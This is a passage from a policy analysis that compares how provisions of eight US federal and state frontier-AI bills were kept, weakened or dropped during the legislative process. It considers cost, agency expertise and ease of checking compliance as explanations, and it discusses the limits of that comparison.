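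The table leaves out changes that affect a whole bill, because counting them would mark every row as weakened and hide the differences between provisions. It therefore understates how far the bills narrowed. For example, SB 53 covered fewer companies after its revenue threshold rose to $500 million, and the PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) stopped covering independent regulators. The table counts a lower maximum fine only under liability. But SB 1047 stopped fining most violations that had not caused harm, so the duties that lost their fines count as weakened.

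| Provision | TEST AI (C) | S. 3312 (C) | S. 4178 (C) | S. 4495 (C) | SB 1047 (C P S) | SB 53 (C P S) | RAISE (S) | SB 315 (P S) | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testbeds | W | n/c | W | – | K K V | K K K | – | n/c | 1 of 4 |
| Voluntary standards | A | n/c | W | – | W K V | – | – | – | 0 of 3 |
| Rules for agency use | – | – | – | W | – | – | – | – | 0 of 1 |
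| Published safety frameworks | – | – | – | – | W K V | A K K | K | K K | 3 of 4 |
| Incident reporting | – | – | – | K | W K V | A W K | W | K K | 3 of 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | – | – | – | – | K K V | K W K | – | K K | 2 of 3 |
| Independent audit | – | – | – | – | A K V | R | – | K K | 1 of 3 |
| Risk assessments sent to government | – | W | – | W | W K V | A? K K | n/c | n/c | 1 of 4 |
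| Dedicated regulator | – | – | – | – | R | – | A | – | 1 of 2 |
| Power to stop a release | – | – | – | – | K K V | – | R | – | 0 of 2 |
| Liability | – | K | – | – | W K V | A W? K | W | K K | 3 of 5 |

The row on risk assessments includes certificates and similar documents that companies must send to officials. The power to stop a release means the power to block a model because it is dangerous. S. 3312 ruled out that power. Question marks show changes to SB 53 that could have been made at either the committee or the passage stage.

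The "kept" rating for the Illinois audit is doubtful. The duty, the companies bound and the fine did not change, but the final text lets auditors report less and gives the state less access to what they write. A strict reader could call that "weakened". It is rated "kept" because the ratings depend only on the main duty. New York's safety frameworks are also rated "kept", even though the state lost its right to see nearly everything in them. If both ratings changed to "weakened", the only audit duty to become law would be a reduced one.

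These are the totals by stage:

| Stage | Kept | Weakened | Removed | Added | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 7 | 11 | 2 | 6 | – |
| Passage | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Signature | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the weakening happened in committee, partly because six of the eight bills have marks for that stage and only three have marks for passage. Late changes could still be major. New York's bill lost its release ban at signature, and a week before the final vote SB 53 lost its rule on thefts that injure nobody.

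The table compares versions of 36 proposed provisions across the eight bills, one per cell. Fifteen became law in some form, all in three states. Published frameworks survived best. Incident reporting and liability also became law in all three states, though often in weaker form, but neither of the two powers to stop a release did.

The totals depend on which bills are counted. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill on AI standards and research and another on voluntary reporting of AI flaws, apparently with few substantive cuts. Including these two bills would add at least three "kept" marks at the committee stage, nearly closing the gap between "kept" and "weakened".

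### How much enacted federal AI law binds government

Eight well-known bills may not be typical. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, allows a broader check. The observatory's *Documentation* describes a field for documents that primarily apply to the government rather than to private behavior. Its two analyses of enacted federal law don't report a total for that field, so the share that applies mainly to the government has to be estimated from where the provisions came from.

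The first analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, covers 147 AI laws and parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. About three quarters of them (111) come from defense authorization acts, and most of those give instructions to the Defense Department or another government body. Some of the other 36 also concern government, such as one on NIST's power to build testbeds.

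The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) supports this finding with a separate count. It lists 27 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers, but only one federal law, the Take It Down Act, which was enacted after the period the AGORA analysis covers. Government's share of enacted federal AI provisions is therefore probably above three quarters.

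The Emerging Technology Observatory found in its second analysis that most of these provisions commission studies, fund activities, bring people together or call for further policies, and very few set performance requirements for AI systems. Security was the most common risk they addressed, followed by reliability and safety.

Committees may not be the main cause of this emphasis on security and government. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents, including proposals that never became law. The documents covered security and robustness more than most social and economic risks, and public administration and national security more than finance or health care. If the proposals share this emphasis, some of it was there before any committee met. A language model classified the documents and was compared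 with human reviewers on only six of them, so small differences in the results mean little.

AGORA's field would also not show how the TEST AI Act changed. The database labels the 2023 Senate version as applying primarily to government because its duties fell on NIST and other agencies. But that version also supported oversight of commercial AI, and the committee removed that support.

State legislatures showed a similar preference for rules on government. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked 210 state bills from 2025 that could affect private AI development or use. About 9% became law, and most of those concerned government use or state investment. But in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) report that New York legislators introduced 30 bills on public agencies' use of AI in 2025, and few became law.

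### Who bears the cost

In the table, provisions that mainly give work to government did not survive committee more often than those that bind companies. Excluding provisions that were new at the committee stage, six of the eight that mainly involve government (research, voluntary standards, agency rules and regulators) were weakened or removed, compared with seven of the twelve that bind companies. The difference is too small to mean much, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if legislators were protecting companies from costs.

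AGORA's figures suggest that cost has more effect on which federal bills pass than on which provisions survive within a bill. A sponsor can add an instruction for the Defense Department to a must-pass bill without provoking industry opposition. The four Senate bills of 2024 were not attached to a must-pass bill, so their modest provisions on research and standards failed along with those that would have bound companies.

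No voluntary-standards provision in the table succeeded, but some voluntary programs do not need a new law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that NIST's risk framework survived the revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the AI Safety Institute continued under a new name.

The cost a duty added for companies explains its survival better than its total cost does. Most large developers already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them added little expense. Audits were a new cost, and a power to stop a release could cost a company the income from its most valuable product. Survival follows this order fairly closely, with frameworks surviving most often and powers to stop a release least often.

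However, cost can't explain why California legislators cut the Frontier Model Division while New York's governor and legislature added a new regulatory office, because developers were to pay for both.

### Whether a capable agency exists

A legislature might reasonably drop a duty that no agency has the staff to supervise. This fits the loss of New York's release ban, which would have required officials to judge whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. It also fits the survival of incident reporting in California, since the Office of Emergency Services did not need to evaluate a model to receive a report about it.

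The TEST AI Act is a counterexample. NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories were among the government bodies best equipped to test AI, but the committee replaced their permanent testbeds with a pilot.

The lack of an expert agency was an argument against some forms of oversight, but it left room for others, and legislators can also build the missing expertise. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* describes how Utah set up an office to study AI and develop expertise instead of imposing broad duties on companies. Illinois assigned the detailed checking to private auditors and delayed the first audits until 2028.

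Agencies' lack of expertise can even be an argument for a bill. In its report on S. 4495, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that limited resources and technical capacity had led many agencies to outsource AI to vendors. Some agencies then relied on systems whose decisions they didn't understand. Partly for this reason, the committee wanted agencies to get documents from vendors and test high-risk systems. Requiring agencies to have expertise first would exclude the ones that most needed the rules.

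### Whether anyone can check compliance

Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that states tended to regulate their own use of AI first, and then harms that are easy to see and enforce against. Texas, for example, considered 19 bills on child safety and biometrics, including sexual deepfakes, and passed five. Officials can establish whether someone published a deepfake of a child more easily than whether a company took reasonable care with a new model.

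The same idea may explain why requirements to publish a framework tended to survive. Anyone can check whether a company has posted one, though not whether the company follows it.

But several provisions that would have made checking easier were cut or weakened. SB 53 lost its audits, New York dropped its rule on test records, and Illinois let companies redact more of the audit report. A duty is more likely to survive if it is easy to check, but legislatures seem less willing to give outsiders the means to check the harder duties.

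The next table summarizes the three reasons for four provisions. The entries are judgments, apart from the last column.

| Provision | New cost to large developers | Expertise officials need | Can outsiders check compliance? | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Low | Little | Publication yes, practice rarely | 3 of 4 |
| Incident reporting | Low | Some | Rarely, unless harm is visible | 3 of 5 |
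| Independent audit | Moderate | Some, with private auditors doing most of the work | Partly, through the published report | 1 of 3 |
| Power to stop a release | Possibly very high | A great deal | Yes, once there is an order | 0 of 2 |

In these rows, the duties that cost companies more also take more expertise to enforce, so the table can't separate the two effects. A duty that costs companies a lot but takes little expertise to enforce, such as a large fixed fee for every model released, would be a better test, but none of the eight bills had one.

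### Limits of the comparison

The table covers only eight bills, all of which attracted unusual attention or advanced unusually far. By comparison, the ACLU (2026) and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility analyzed 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between 2023 and mid-April 2025. Three of the eight bills in the table became law, compared with about 9% of the bills in Gluck and colleagues' study.

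The bills are not independent. Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, which account for 17 of the 36 cells, and New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from SB 53. Published frameworks became law in three states, but that is closer to one successful design copied twice than to three separate tests.

Larger collections have selection problems of their own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify AGORA's documents and found that 43% of those classified as binding law were enacted. That figure is not the chance that an AI bill will pass, because AGORA gives priority to adopted policies and splits large laws into many documents, so one defense act can add dozens of enacted documents.

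The codes depend on judgment too. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, reports a test in which two pairs of reviewers separately applied AGORA's 77 thematic codes to 21 documents. Their agreement averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes. No one has tested the survival table this way, and deciding whether a duty became weaker is probably harder than deciding whether a document mentions bias.

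Sponsors may also ask for more than they expect to get. Suppose a senator wants a $1 million fine, files a bill with a $10 million fine and gives up the difference in committee. The table records a weakened provision, but the senator got what she wanted. The table would show the same result for a senator who wanted $10 million and settled for $1 million. Without drafts or private messages, we can't tell the two cases apart.

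Some provisions that advocates request never make it into a bill. The Future of Life Institute asked for changes to S. 3312 that would have let the commerce secretary keep a system off the market if its reported risks were unacceptable. It also wanted maximum fines to rise with a company's gross receipts. The committee's version included neither change. The table marks the power to block a release with a dash because the sponsors had never included it.

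Outside pressure can have the same effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and attached conditions to some federal money, but he listed child safety and data centers among the subjects that states could still regulate. States then turned toward those subjects, and Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) argues that the threat of preemption probably contributed. A comparison of bill texts misses any frontier safety bill that a legislator decided not to file for fear of a lawsuit.

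Here, "removed" means only that one bill dropped a provision, which may still succeed later or in another legislature. Illinois enacted audit requirements eleven months after California dropped them, and the FRONTIER Act proposed a federal power to suspend dangerous models four months after New York repealed its release ban.

### Political, administrative and technical feasibility

A provision's survival in a legislature is evidence that it is politically feasible, meaning that enough people with power over the bill will accept it. A provision is administratively feasible if some organization has the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out, and technically feasible if methods exist that can do what the law requires. It can be feasible in any one of these ways without being feasible in the others.

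Comparing scores for paired applications would be a cheap and technically simple way to test the hiring model that gives low scores to people with career breaks. Yet the Senate Commerce Committee's version of S. 4178 would have banned agencies from encouraging such checks as a matter of equity. The decision reflected a political dispute over bias and does not show that testing for bias is impractical.

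The federal inventories of AI uses had the opposite problem. Congress required them, and listing the systems an agency uses takes no new science, but some agencies still compiled them poorly.

*AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 pieces of legislation on disclosing AI-generated content and watermarking it, which means embedding a signal that shows AI made it. Seven became law, six in five US states and the seventh the European Union's AI Act. None of the ten US federal bills did. Such laws may demand more than the technology can do, since a legislature can't ensure that a required watermark will still be detectable after someone crops an image or rewrites a paragraph.

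Illinois's audit has to be politically, administratively and technically feasible. The legislature has settled the political question for now. Administrative feasibility will depend on whether enough qualified auditors are available by 2028. Technical feasibility is easier to achieve because auditors only have to assess compliance. Judging whether a model is safe would be much harder, since the science of evaluating AI is still new.
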